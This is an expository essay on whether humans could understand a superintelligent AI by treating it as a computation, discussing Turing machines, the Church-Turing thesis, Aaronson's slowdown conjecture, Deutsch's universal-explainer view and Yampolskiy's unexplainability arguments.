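# Could humans understand a superintelligent mind by analysing it as a computation?

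## What it means to analyse a mind as a computation

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every intellectual field. Writers on artificial intelligence often assume that humans could never understand such a mind. A simple argument against this assumption is that a mind running on a computer is a computation, a process that moves from state to state by fixed rules, so a person can write down and check each step. With enough paper and time, someone could in principle work through all of its thinking by hand. Some conclude that the mind would be too fast for humans but never incomprehensible to them. Others reply that a person can follow every step of a process without understanding why it works.

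Both camps take their vocabulary from the theory of computation, which began in the 1930s, before anyone had built an electronic computer.

### The clerk and the paper

In the 1930s a "computer" was a person. Many thousands of people in business, government and research calculated by rote for a living, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes the Turing machine as an idealised picture of their work. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), the British mathematician Alan Turing considered what a man with a pencil and squared paper can do in one step. The man can take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. Turing's example was a reader who has to tick off the figures of Theorem 157767733443477 in pencil to be sure of finding the right theorem. The man can use only a finite number of different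 symbols, because with infinitely many some would look too alike to tell apart. Turing allowed him only finitely many "states of mind" for a similar reason. What the man does next depends only on his state of mind and the symbols in front of him.

A Turing machine is this clerk without the inessentials. It has a finite number of internal states, a paper tape of squares, and a head that scans one square at a time. At each step it can write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change its state, and a table of rules fixes which of these it does. Turing's first example prints 0 1 0 1 0 1 and so on without end, with a blank square after each figure. It starts in state 1 on a blank tape and needs only four rules:

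| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Print 0, move right | 2 |
| 2 | Move right | 3 |
| 3 | Print 1, move right | 4 |
| 4 | Move right | 1 |

The clerk needs paper because, as Turing put it, human memory is "necessarily limited". Some of what the clerk writes is the answer and the rest is rough notes. Writing more notes lets the clerk work with a simpler state of mind. Turing imagined a clerk who does a single step, writes a note on how to continue, goes away, forgets all about it and comes back another day to continue from the note, which replaces the state of mind. The argument doesn't require the same clerk to come back, so different clerks could carry out one computation over many generations.

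The logician Kurt Gödel thought Turing had overlooked the fact that a mind keeps developing as it is used, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. This may be a fair worry about human mathematicians, but it has much less force against a mind that runs on a computer. Such a mind has to store whatever it learns as symbols in memory, which Turing's model already represents as symbols on the tape.

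### What the paper adds

A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no paper to write on, cannot check whether the brackets balance in every string, as they do in "(())" but not in "(()". It reads each string once from left to right. If it has 100 states, then at least two of the 101 strings made of 0 to 100 opening brackets must leave it in the same state. Suppose those two have 40 and 70 brackets. If 40 closing brackets follow each, the first string balances and the second does not. But the automaton was in the same state both times and has read the same symbols since, so it gives the same answer to both, and one answer is wrong. An automaton with more states fails in the same way at deeper nesting.

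A clerk with paper needs only a few states to check whether brackets balance at any depth, as long as the paper does not run out. He makes a mark for every opening bracket and erases one for every closing bracket. The string balances if he always has a mark to erase when he reaches a closing bracket and has none left at the end.

A brain has finitely many cells and, on Turing's assumption, finitely many states worth distinguishing. By itself it therefore has the same limits as a finite automaton, and it can exceed them only by using external memory, such as pencil and paper. A laptop with fixed memory is also a finite automaton, with an enormous number of states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* likewise states that modern digital computers can compute any function that an algorithm can compute "for as long as they have time and memory".

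No ordinary computer, whatever its size, can compute more than a Turing machine or the clerk with his paper. Turing considered a machine that reads many squares at once and jumps several squares in a single move, and found that a machine limited to one square at a time can do the same work in more steps. Adding tapes, symbols or thousands of parallel processors also changes the number of steps but not which functions can be computed.

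This gives an exact meaning to the claim that a superintelligent computer would be "of the same computational kind as ours". The claim means that a person with enough paper and time can compute any function the computer can. Two systems of the same kind can still differ in speed, memory and the program they run, and the program is what anyone trying to understand a mind would want to know about.

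### One machine for every program

So far each task has needed its own table of rules. Turing noticed that a table is a finite list, so a clerk can write it as a string of symbols or as a single whole number. The four-rule machine above becomes a 47-digit number. He then designed one machine, the universal machine, that starts with any machine's table, written this way, on its tape and prints whatever that machine would print.

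The universal machine imitates another machine by a simple routine. It records on its tape the symbols the other machine has written so far, the square under that machine's head and its current state. It compares the state and the symbol on that square with each rule in the machine's description in turn until it finds the one that applies. Then it writes out the new situation, prints any new figure, and begins again. The universal machine's own table of rules stays the same, however complicated the machine it imitates.

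A person can also follow that table. Turing wrote in 1948 that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, "is in effect a universal machine". In his 1945 design for an early electronic computer, he described the problems it could solve as a subset of those that clerks could solve "working to fixed rules, and without understanding". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes both remarks. Much of the dispute about superintelligence is over whether people who could carry out a mind's computation by following rules could also understand it.

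Many AI systems draw random numbers as they run, so their rules alone don't determine every step. Turing allowed for this with what he called choice machines, which stop at certain points and wait for an outside operator to make an arbitrary choice. To retrace a particular run, a clerk needs a record of the numbers drawn, which together with the rules determines every step.

### The Church-Turing thesis and physics

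An effective method, in the logicians' sense, is a finite list of exact instructions that a human could carry out with paper and pencil in a finite number of steps, without any insight or ingenuity. The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent claim in 1936 using a different definition, and Turing showed that the two definitions cover exactly the same functions. Later attempts to define an effective method have all produced the same class of functions, which is a large part of why logicians accept the thesis. It is less clear whether the thesis can be proved, because "effective" is an informal notion. Turing remarked that propaganda suited a closely related claim better than proof, though Saul Kripke and others have since offered proofs.

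The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a clerk can calculate, but people often read more into it. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* collects examples from well-known philosophers. Daniel Dennett, for instance, credited Turing with proving that his universal machine can compute any function that any computer of any architecture can compute. Turing proved this only for functions that some Turing machine can compute. An imaginary machine that performed each step in half the time of the previous one would complete infinitely many steps in a finite time. It could then determine, for any program, whether that program ever halts, which no Turing machine can do.

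Whether a computer can simulate every physical system is a question for physics. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, David Deutsch (1985) proposed a physical version of the Church-Turing thesis: a universal computing machine that operates by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. He pointed out that classical physics and the Turing machine do not strictly obey this principle, because classical quantities vary continuously and a Turing machine moves in discrete steps, so he introduced a quantum generalisation of the machine. A weaker version requires only simulation to any chosen accuracy. Quanta Magazine (2015) discussed a form of the weaker version that also requires the simulation to be efficient. Nobody had then derived that form from the laws of physics, partly because nobody knows how to combine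 quantum mechanics with general relativity. The 2023 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry still treats the truth of the physical thesis as an open question.

The physical thesis matters only for brains and for a superintelligence built out of something other than digital computers. A mind that runs as software on digital chips is already a program, so Turing's argument is enough to show that a clerk can trace it, whatever the final laws of physics turn out to be.

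### The assumption that minds are computations

Anyone who asks whether humans could understand a superintelligent mind by analysing it as a computation assumes that the mind is one. The general form of this assumption is the computational theory of mind, the view that thinking is a kind of computation. *The Computational Theory of Mind* (Colombo and Piccinini, 2023) defends this view by citing its contribution to the mind-body problem, its explanations of mental phenomena, and the success of computational modelling and artificial intelligence. It also lists what the theory has yet to accommodate, including consciousness and how the brain works.

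In the classical form of the theory, thought is operations on structured symbols, and in the connectionist form it is activity in a network of simple units. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports a long-standing doubt about whether networks can account for logical reasoning. The difference hardly matters for tracing, because a neural network on a digital chip is a very long series of additions, multiplications and similar operations that a clerk can do.

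Some philosophers and scientists reject the assumption that a mind is a computation. John Searle accepted that a digital computer could simulate the operations of a brain, but used his Chinese Room thought experiment to argue that running a program is not enough for a mind to understand anything. Roger Penrose has argued that human mathematical insight exceeds what any Turing machine can do, though many logicians think he is mistaken. Those who debate whether humans could understand a superintelligence grant the assumption, at least for the sake of argument.

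### Faster minds and better minds

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made "superintelligence" the standard term for any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every domain of interest.

Bostrom also distinguished between kinds of superintelligence. A *speed* superintelligence does everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. If it runs ten thousand times faster than a human brain, it does a year's thinking in about 53 minutes. Its slowdown factor, which is how many times slower it would have to run for a human to follow it, is then ten thousand. At that reduced speed, a human could follow it as they would an ordinary colleague. A *quality* superintelligence is at least as fast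 as a human and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than chimpanzees. A chimpanzee could not follow an algebra lecture even if the lecturer spoke slowly, and slowing down a quality superintelligence would not obviously help a human follow it either.

Computability theory does not distinguish a human mind from a superintelligent one. Both would be programs that a universal machine could run. Deutsch denies that they would differ in quality, setting aside speed and memory, and much of the disagreement is about whether he is right.

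### Tracing, predicting and understanding

"Analysing" a computation can mean three different things, and an argument that establishes one can seem to establish another. Turing's four-rule machine is simple enough to show how they differ.

*Tracing* a computation means carrying it out or following it step by step, with or without understanding why it works. Anyone who can read the table can do this. Turing's argument shows that any program on an ordinary computer can be traced in principle, but it puts no limit on how long that would take.

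*Predicting* means knowing what the machine will do before it does it. Every even-numbered figure is a 1, so we know that the millionth figure is a 1 without printing the 999,999 before it. An onlooker who had watched the tape for an hour would guess the next figure correctly without seeing the table. Someone who has the table may still be unable to predict what the machine will do. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, opens with Turing's warning against assuming that a mind which learns a fact immediately sees all its consequences.

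In 1936 Turing had proved the stronger result that no machine can determine, from the description of an arbitrary machine, whether that machine will ever print a 0. He first showed that no method can tell, from any machine's description, whether the machine goes on printing figures for ever. Suppose such a method existed. Then one could build a machine H that runs through all possible descriptions in order, uses the method to pick out the machines that print for ever, and prints the first figure of the first such machine, the second figure of the second, and so on. H itself would print for ever, so it would eventually reach its own description, say in 500th place. To print its own 500th figure, it would first have to work out its own 500th figure, so it would loop without printing anything more. The method therefore cannot exist, and Turing derived the result about printing a 0 from this.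 The theorem rules out a single method that works for every machine, but particular machines can still be easy to settle. The four-rule machine, for example, prints a 0 at its first step.

*Understanding* a system means having an account, short enough to reason with, of why it does what it does and what it would do if things were different. For this machine, the account is that the four states form a loop, and each lap prints one 0 and one 1. This explains why the pattern never breaks. We can also use it to work out what a changed machine would do without running it. If the third rule printed a 0 instead of a 1, the tape would fill with 0s. A clerk could correctly trace a million steps, one rule at a time, without noticing the loop, and so without understanding the machine.

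## The case that humans could understand any such mind, given enough time

Scott Aaronson and David Deutsch, who both work on the theory of quantum computers, have argued that a superintelligence could think faster than humans but not in ways that humans could never understand. Both start from universality, the fact that one machine can run every program. Aaronson imagines slowing the superintelligence down until a human could keep up with it, while Deutsch imagines speeding up the human instead.

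### The ceiling on computing power

In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that people would be able to upload their brains to computers by around 2045. Aaronson thought the laws of physics allowed this but guessed that human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away. He had "real trouble" with only one idea, that future AIs would be no more comprehensible to us than we are to dogs.

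Aaronson compared this idea to a natural mistake about computers, which is to expect some further kind of machine to stand as far above Turing machines as they stand above finite automata. A Turing machine can check nested brackets and a finite automaton can't, but past a certain threshold every machine can simulate every other, and they differ only in speed. Aaronson called this a "ceiling to computational expressive power". He wrote that a human who thought ten thousand times faster than we do would be impressive, but that we could still understand what happened after such beings arrived "by playing it in extreme slow motion".

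Written out as premises, the argument looks like this:

1. Above a low threshold, every ordinary computer can simulate every other. This is a theorem.
2. The superintelligent mind is a computation that such a computer could run. For software on digital chips this is true by construction. For a mind made of anything else it is a claim about physics.
3. A human with enough paper and time is above the threshold. This is a theorem about Turing's idealised clerk, and it assumes that real people could keep to the rules for long enough.
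4. A human could therefore trace the mind if it ran slowly enough. This follows from the first three premises.
5. A human who can trace a mind at reduced speed can also understand it. This is a conjecture.

The comparison with automata removes one reason for expecting incomprehensible minds, the feeling that there must always be a higher level. When machines are ranked by which functions they can compute, there is a highest level. But this ranking doesn't measure whether anyone can see why a program works, so levels of understanding might continue past the point where computing power stops increasing.

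"Slow motion" is also ambiguous. It can mean working through a program by hand, or following the thoughts of a mind much like ours at a manageable pace. Aaronson's example of a sped-up human is of the second kind, like Bostrom's speed superintelligence. The theorem guarantees only that we could do the first. To conclude that we could do the second, we would have to know that a superintelligence is something like a person apart from its speed.

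The science fiction writer Greg Egan was more open about this step. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) he pointed out that his 1988 Amiga 500 could be programmed to do anything his 2008 iMac could do, apart from responding to outside events in real time, if he was willing to swap floppy disks all day. He said, "I suspect that something broadly similar applies to minds". He believed that with enough patience and "a very large notebook", humans could understand whatever a race of billion-year-old aliens had to say.

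Egan's aliens are trying to explain themselves, which makes the task easier. A reader who signed as "D" made a similar point below the interview, writing that Einstein could explain all his ideas to people who could never have thought of them. A person analysing a superintelligence as a computation might have no such help. The same reader doubted that universality matters much for intelligence. The chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka run on the same hardware, he wrote, yet Rybka plays about 400 Elo points better. A gap that size means the stronger player can expect about ten points from every eleven games, and here it comes entirely from the program.

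### The constant k

After Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* came out in 2011, Aaronson made his claim more exact. He conjectured that for every physically possible AI there is a constant k such that "a reasonably-intelligent human could understand the AI perfectly well" if the AI ran k times slower. He suggested that k might be around 10^20. He described the conjecture as a strong guess based essentially on the Church-Turing thesis.

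If "understand" meant "trace", the conjecture would be true and almost empty. Suppose a machine takes f steps a second, and a clerk with paper needs at most s seconds to work out any one of them. Then the slowdown factor is

k = f × s

If a machine takes 1,000 steps a second and a clerk needs a minute for each, k is 60,000, and the clerk takes 16 hours and 40 minutes to work through one second of the machine's running. Any finite machine has some top speed f. Its memory is also finite, which limits the work in each step, so s is finite too. Some k therefore exists for every finite machine, whatever it runs. On this reading, the conjecture might also show, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, that a well-trained immortal dog could understand calculus.

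Aaronson wrote "understand", but the constant k adds little to that claim. A finite machine with a finite lifetime can have only finitely many trains of thought, so a large enough k exists exactly when a human could understand each of them in some finite time, however long. The conjecture therefore amounts to saying that a reasonably intelligent human could eventually understand any thought a physically possible AI could have. The Church-Turing thesis doesn't establish this, because it is about what a clerk can calculate.

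The conjecture also allows a different k for each AI and sets no upper limit on k, so it could be true even if each generation of AI took a million times longer to follow than the one before.

Aaronson also relied on the same idea when discussing the Doomsday Argument, which treats each of us as a random sample from all the observers like us who will ever live, and concludes that we are probably not among the very first. One objection is that future AIs would be a different class of observer. Aaronson told a reader that he could accept beings who operate a million times faster than he does, but that the Church-Turing thesis made it hard for him to put them in a separate class.

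### What simulation costs

One machine can usually simulate another with a fairly small slowdown. In 1966 Fred Hennie and Richard Stearns proved that a Turing machine with two tapes can simulate T steps of a machine with any number of tapes in about T log T steps. If T is 10^20, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 66, so the two-tape machine takes about 66 steps per original step, multiplied by a constant that depends on the other machine's table of rules.

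For a machine with a fixed memory, k is a constant. The overhead comes from moving around the tape, and such a machine uses a limited amount of tape, so the overhead levels off as the run gets longer. Without a limit on memory, the overhead can keep growing with the length of the run, so no single constant covers every run.

A mind that ran on a quantum computer could take far more work to simulate. Quantum computers can't compute any function that a Turing machine can't, so Aaronson's ceiling still applies, but they may reach some answers much sooner. A clerk generally needs 2^n numbers to write down the state of n qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. For 50 qubits that is about 10^15 numbers, and every further qubit doubles the total. The clerk could save paper by adding up the contributions to the final answer one at a time, but the number of contributions also grows exponentially.

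Nobody has found a classical method that is fast for every quantum computation, or proved that none exists. If none exists, k would still be finite for a quantum mind, but it could be exponentially larger than for an ordinary mind of the same size. Watching the quantum computer at work would not solve this, because measuring the qubits partway through disturbs the computation. These problems don't arise for a mind that runs on ordinary chips.

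### Speed and insight

Aaronson has since written about superintelligence several times. He wrote that deep learning had worked far better than anyone had good reason to expect a decade earlier, and that people had to update their views to be intellectually honest. This is relevant to how soon a superintelligence might arrive, but his claim that we could understand one doesn't depend on the date.

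The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that "general intelligence" and "superintelligence" are not useful concepts for AI. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, replied that nearly everyone would call a computer superintelligent if it said whatever Albert Einstein would have said but thought a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. The example fits the conjecture well, since k is about a thousand and the slowed-down mind is Einstein's.

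Pinker answered that a constant speed-up is of little use when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If there are 2^n theories that take n bits to write down, someone who tests them one by one and becomes a thousand times faster can reach theories only about ten bits longer than before. Pinker wrote that finding the right theory depends on the quality of the intelligence, which steers the search towards the tiny region where true theories are likely to lie. Aaronson objected that his machine already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts before he sped it up.

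Both men therefore treat the talent for finding shortcuts as separate from speed. This is a problem for the view that extra time would let an ordinary person do what a superintelligence does. It is less of a problem for Aaronson's conjecture, which claims only that the person could understand the AI once it had been slowed down, because following a theory that someone else has found is usually far easier than finding it.

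In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Aaronson described a mind that would surpass the mathematician John von Neumann as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person, in understanding and insight and not just in memory or calculating speed. He saw no reason why the human brain should be near the limit of what physics allows, because the birth canal, the need to move about and the energy supply had all restricted its size. He said much the same on the podcast AXRP (2023).

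The existence of such a mind is compatible with the k conjecture. The mind would have ideas that no human would ever have had, but humans could still follow each one given enough time. This is a bolder claim than the one about a sped-up human in 2008, because it requires that time can make up for even a very large difference in insight.

### Deutsch's two halves

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, a 2022 interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI capable of every type of human thinking, would not be fundamentally more intelligent than a human. Deutsch divides the question into hardware and software.

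On the hardware side, Deutsch said that our brains can run any program, subject only to limits of speed and memory. For example, some versions of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a list of cities, would take a brain longer than the age of the universe to solve. But we can add speed and memory. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than the brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

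Pencil and paper are early examples of tools that extend human thinking. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch attributes to Einstein the remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I." People who cannot multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads can do so easily on paper, and computers help much more.

Deutsch argued that even if a superior mind had special hardware, with circuits suited to concepts that our brains can't form, people could add equivalent hardware to their own brains. He reasoned that a specialised part of a brain is connected to the rest by electrical signals and chemicals, like any other part, so an artificial device that computed the same signals and chemical changes would do the same job. He gave the example of adding such a device for someone born without whatever part of the brain is responsible for love.

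Even if this reply is right, a human might need new parts to understand a superintelligence. Aaronson's conjecture is about humans as they are now, with the AI slowed down. But Deutsch's conclusion would still be true if the only humans who understood the superintelligence had rebuilt much of their brains. Patel doubted that human speed and memory could be expanded so easily.

For the software half of the argument, Deutsch holds that humans are universal explainers, able to create and understand any explanation that can be understood at all. Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) draws on the philosopher Karl Popper to explain how they do this. People guess at explanations and then criticise their guesses, which is also how children learn language and customs. Deutsch took Popper's argument to imply that every thinking being, biological or artificial, must create knowledge in fundamentally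 the same way.

Together, the two halves come to this:

1. A human brain with external memory is a universal computer. This is a theorem about the idealised clerk, together with a claim from physics and neuroscience that the brain is a computer.
2. Universal computers differ only in their speed, their memory and the programs they run. This is a theorem.
3. Technology can raise human speed and memory to the level of any other mind's. This is a conjecture about future engineering.
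4. Every thinking being creates explanations by guessing and criticising. This is a conjecture.
5. Humans can in this way reach every explanation that any mind can reach. This is a conjecture too, and it is the claim that humans are universal explainers.
6. A superintelligence therefore could have no explanation that humans, suitably equipped, could not come to grasp. This follows from the third and fifth premises.

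Deutsch does not claim that we could predict such a mind. He wrote that, without running an AGI, nobody could prove from its initial state what it will never think. He regards this unpredictability as a mark of a real thinker, because an AGI has to choose its own ideas and goals as it goes along.

### The reply to Martin Rees

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's, and that intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe might understand them. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch considers two readings of this suggestion. If our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them. If our brains lack something that no automation could supply, Deutsch argues, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable, which Deutsch compares to an appeal to the supernatural.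 He writes that if we are willing to believe in a realm that only superhumans can explain, we might as well have kept the myth of Persephone, which the Greeks used to explain winter.

But Rees's suggestion can mean that the world has an explanation that some beings have but humans can't grasp. Deutsch can treat this as equivalent to the world having no explanation only if humans can grasp every explanation, which is what Rees doubts. The reply is therefore weak against anyone who has not already accepted the fifth premise.

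When Patel asked what could falsify the view that all interesting problems are soluble, Deutsch answered that no experiment could, because it is a philosophical theory. He also argued that anyone who says something is impossible has to explain why, as mathematicians have done for undecidable propositions, which no proof can settle. Even there, he said, the limit is on calculation. If the laws of physics contained an undecidable function, physicists could write it as f(x) and study its properties, although they could not calculate its values.

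Deutsch is right that a limit on computing something need not be a limit on understanding it. For example, Turing proved that no general method can determine whether any given machine will ever print a 0. Anyone who follows the proof understands both the question and why no general method can answer it.

His demand for an explanation is also reasonable, but not having seen a good argument for a limit is weak evidence that no limit exists. Aaronson made a similar point about brain uploading in 2008, when he warned that an "argument from absence of counterarguments" gets weaker the further it reaches into the future.

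### Universal computers that explain nothing

Deutsch argued in a 2019 essay that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other. He concluded that "human brains can think anything that AGIs can", subject to limits of speed and memory. This passage leaves out the half of the argument about software, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

A universal computer can be very simple. In 1962 Marvin Minsky described a universal Turing machine with seven states and four symbols, so it needs at most 28 rules. With enough tape and the right program on it, that machine could run a superintelligence. Nobody would say that the 28 rules understand anything, or that they could come to understand the mind whose program was on the tape.

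In his essay, Deutsch calls every computer program to date a "Totally Obedient Moron" with no idea what it is doing or why, though many of those programs ran on universal computers. He also told Patel he guessed that changing an ape's brain at the level of individual neurons, without adding any special parts, could give it a fully human intellect. On this view, the ape's brain is already good enough as hardware, but the ape can't explain anything because it is running the wrong program.

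Two brains can therefore be equal as computers while one explains far more than the other. Once we accept that this is true of apes and humans, we can't use the theorems to determine whether it is also true of humans and a superintelligence. That depends on whether the human program is already as general as a program for explaining things can be.

### Differences between people

If all humans are universal explainers, we need to explain why people differ so much in what they manage to learn. Patel cited the National Adult Literacy Survey, which put 21 to 24 per cent of Americans in its lowest level. He described them as unable to find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. Could these people have created the theory of quantum computing, as Deutsch helped to do?

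Deutsch accepted that severe brain damage can put such things out of reach. But if they are out of reach for 24 per cent of people, he said, the cause is "definitely" software. He compared these people to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Some of his relatives had to migrate to a foreign country and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. A person raised in a culture without physics or formal logic would have to learn much more than a language before studying quantum computers, but in his view that person could do so.

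Patel replied with evidence that pointed to the brain itself. He said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, roughly the same as when the same people take the test on two different days, and that skull size has a correlation of about 0.3 with IQ. Deutsch answered that correlations are everywhere and that twin studies can't control for everything. Parents might unknowingly respond to some feature of a child's appearance, which identical twins would share wherever they grew up.

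This is possible, but Deutsch named no such feature, and it would have to affect different families in the same way. He allowed that the hardware theory "might be true" but objected that it explains nothing further. He also said that software can be partly genetic and still be open to change. If so, the twin studies would not refute him even if genes caused most of the differences between people, because the studies measure those differences, not what a person could learn with unlimited time and help.

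The objection applies less to Aaronson's conjecture, which is only about a "reasonably-intelligent" human. But that qualification needs a reason. It is unnecessary if everyone could understand quantum computing given enough time. If some people never could, however slowly someone explained it, then minds differ in ways that time can't make up for, and it would be odd if those differences stopped at the cleverest humans.

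Deutsch's account of prehistory is an extreme version of his reply to Patel. He believes that people with adequate brains lived for hundreds of thousands of years with almost no innovation, because their cultures trained children not to attempt it. If he is right, people with brains like theirs could produce either stone tools or quantum theory, depending on the ideas they grew up with, and universal explainers can go a very long time without explaining much.

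Patel also asked whether creativity might come in degrees. A cat can work out that jumping on a door handle opens the door, without having seen another cat do it. That looks like a limited form of guessing and testing, and human creativity might be another limited form. Deutsch replied that the cat is running a sophisticated program from its genes, which evolved for places such as undergrowth and happens to work on doors. He thinks that the ability to explain arrived in humans in a single jump, as universality does in computers. The threshold for computers is a theorem, but in *The Beginning of Infinity* Deutsch only tentatively assumes that there are no intermediate levels of explainer, and he acknowledges that such levels are conceivable.

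## The case that some of its thinking would stay beyond us

If minds differ in the level of explanation they can reach, humans may not be at the highest level. The arguments for this view apply even if a superintelligence is only a computation. They give other reasons to expect limits on human understanding, such as the length of exact explanations, the logic of self-knowledge, the concepts our brains can form, or the number of things we can hold in mind at once.

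### Exact explanations and short ones

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that advanced AI has both of the properties in the title. He calls an intelligent system *unexplainable* if no explanation of certain decisions it makes can be both 100 per cent accurate and comprehensible. It is *incomprehensible* if no human can completely understand any 100 per cent accurate explanation of certain decisions. Both definitions cover only some of a system's decisions, and Yampolskiy accepts that we can fully explain an AI that plays noughts and crosses.

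His main example is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages using a hundred facts about the applicant. An explanation could list all hundred facts and all the network's weights, the numbers that determine how much each fact counts. That would be exact, but it would only be a copy of the network. An explanation that named the two most important facts would be easy to follow, but the other 98 also contributed, and the network might have decided differently without them.

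Yampolskiy generalises this by comparing explanation to lossless compression, which shortens a file so that a computer can recover the original exactly. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the whole model but keep everything relevant to the decision. Anyone can write the model and its data as one very large whole number, and some whole numbers have no shorter form.

The proof is by counting. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits but only 2^n − 1 shorter strings, including the empty one, so no method can give every n-digit string its own shorter version. Fewer than 2^(n−9) strings have n − 10 digits or fewer, so any given method can shorten fewer than one in 512 of the n-digit strings by ten digits or more.

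This theorem is about strings in general, most of which look like the results of coin tosses. It doesn't show that a superintelligence's decisions are like that. The first million digits of pi also look random, yet a short program can print them all. Computer scientists call the length of the shortest program that prints a string its Kolmogorov complexity. We would have to examine a superintelligent mind to find out whether its workings are more like pi or more like coin tosses.

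Explaining a decision is also easier than compressing the system that made it. Yampolskiy gives the example of a chess program that sacrifices its queen and explains the move by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. This explanation is exact, but it doesn't describe how the program works. How easily a human could follow it depends on the position. There is only one line of play to check if the opponent has a single legal reply each time, but there are 3^11, or 177,147, if the opponent has three. A person could check them all in a few months and still not see why the attack works.

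The phrase "100 per cent accurate" is also ambiguous, because it can mean that an explanation contains nothing false or that it leaves nothing out. Suppose the mortgage network refuses everyone whose income is below a certain figure, whatever the other 99 facts are. This rule leaves out nearly all of the network, but it is true, and it explains why applicants below that figure were refused. The compression argument applies only to explanations that leave nothing out. Yampolskiy could fairly reply that many decisions of a large network may follow no such simple rule, but that claim would need evidence from those networks.

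Yampolskiy thinks that an AI limited to decisions it can explain would make worse decisions, which might itself be unsafe. This is true only if the best decision sometimes has no explanation that people can understand, which is what he set out to prove. If he is right, people who insist on understanding their AI will have to accept a less capable one.

Yampolskiy also uses Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent set of axioms for arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof. He argues that if decisions are like mathematical conjectures and explanations are like proofs, then some decisions have no explanation. But an AI reaches a decision in a finite number of steps, and the record of those steps proves that the program reaches that decision. The claim that the decision was the best one may have no proof, but in that case the AI has no proof of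 it either, unless it relies on axioms that we don't accept.

### Small minds and large ones

Yampolskiy also argues from the number of states a mind can be in. A human mind has finitely many, and some possible minds have far more. By the pigeonhole principle, if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two. A human therefore can't have a separate mental state for every state of a larger mind, and Yampolskiy concludes that a human could never fully understand such a mind.

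Turing's clerk already gets round the brain's limited number of states by writing on paper. Understanding a system also doesn't require a separate mental state for each of its states. A counter with enough digits has more states than any brain, but a child can understand that it goes up by one at every tick and returns to zero when it is full.

Yampolskiy also points to the hierarchy of automata, which Aaronson used to argue that computing power has a ceiling. Yampolskiy thinks people reach that ceiling only in theory. He cites a model by Manuel Blum and Santosh Vempala that places human computation, in practice, in a much more restricted class. Their model describes what people can compute in their heads, for instance to produce passwords, so it doesn't show that someone with paper and years to work would be equally limited.

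Yampolskiy then compares human short-term memory, which holds about seven items, with a machine's, which might hold a trillion. The machine's memory would still be finite, but it would look infinite to an unaided human. He concludes that people and superintelligent systems do not belong to the same class of automata, though he adds that "theoretically, given infinite time" they do.

This is a large concession, because Yampolskiy accepts the theorem behind Aaronson's argument and moves the dispute from what is possible in principle to what people could do in practice. He could concede even more, since tracing any run that ends takes a finite time, though that time may be enormous. A person who read one item every second without sleeping would need about 31,700 years to read a trillion items.

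Yampolskiy and Aaronson may both be right, because a superintelligent mind could be comprehensible in Aaronson's sense but take too long for any human to comprehend. If the slowdown factor is as large as Aaronson guessed, a human would need about three trillion years to follow one second of the AI's thinking.

Yampolskiy also proposes measuring the difficulty of an idea by the minimum intelligence needed to understand it. He predicts a barrier to human understanding at an IQ of about 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. In support, he notes that students who want to study mathematical sciences average 163 on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American admissions test, while those who want to study history average 148.

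But an IQ score only ranks people against each other, and nobody has worked out what score a given idea requires. The GRE is also timed, and the people who take it have chosen different subjects. It can't show that the historians would never understand the mathematics even with unlimited time, which is what Aaronson's conjecture is about.

### A blind spot about oneself

Yampolskiy also appeals to earlier work by Arthur Charlesworth, who has proved theorems about the limits of self-understanding. In *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), Charlesworth asks whether humans could ever fully comprehend the input and output of their own cognition, meaning which answers people give to which questions.

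Charlesworth takes his test of comprehension from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote in 1973 that people do not really understand something until they have taught it to a computer, by expressing it as an algorithm. We would pass this test for human cognition only if we wrote programs that accurately simulate it and also understood those programs. Writing a program that learns a task from data isn't enough. Charlesworth notes that people often write such programs because they don't know how they do the task themselves, as with classifying photographs.

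If a superintelligence runs as software, the algorithm already exists, so the first half of the requirement is easy to meet. The second half depends on what it takes to comprehend a program, which Knuth's criterion doesn't specify.

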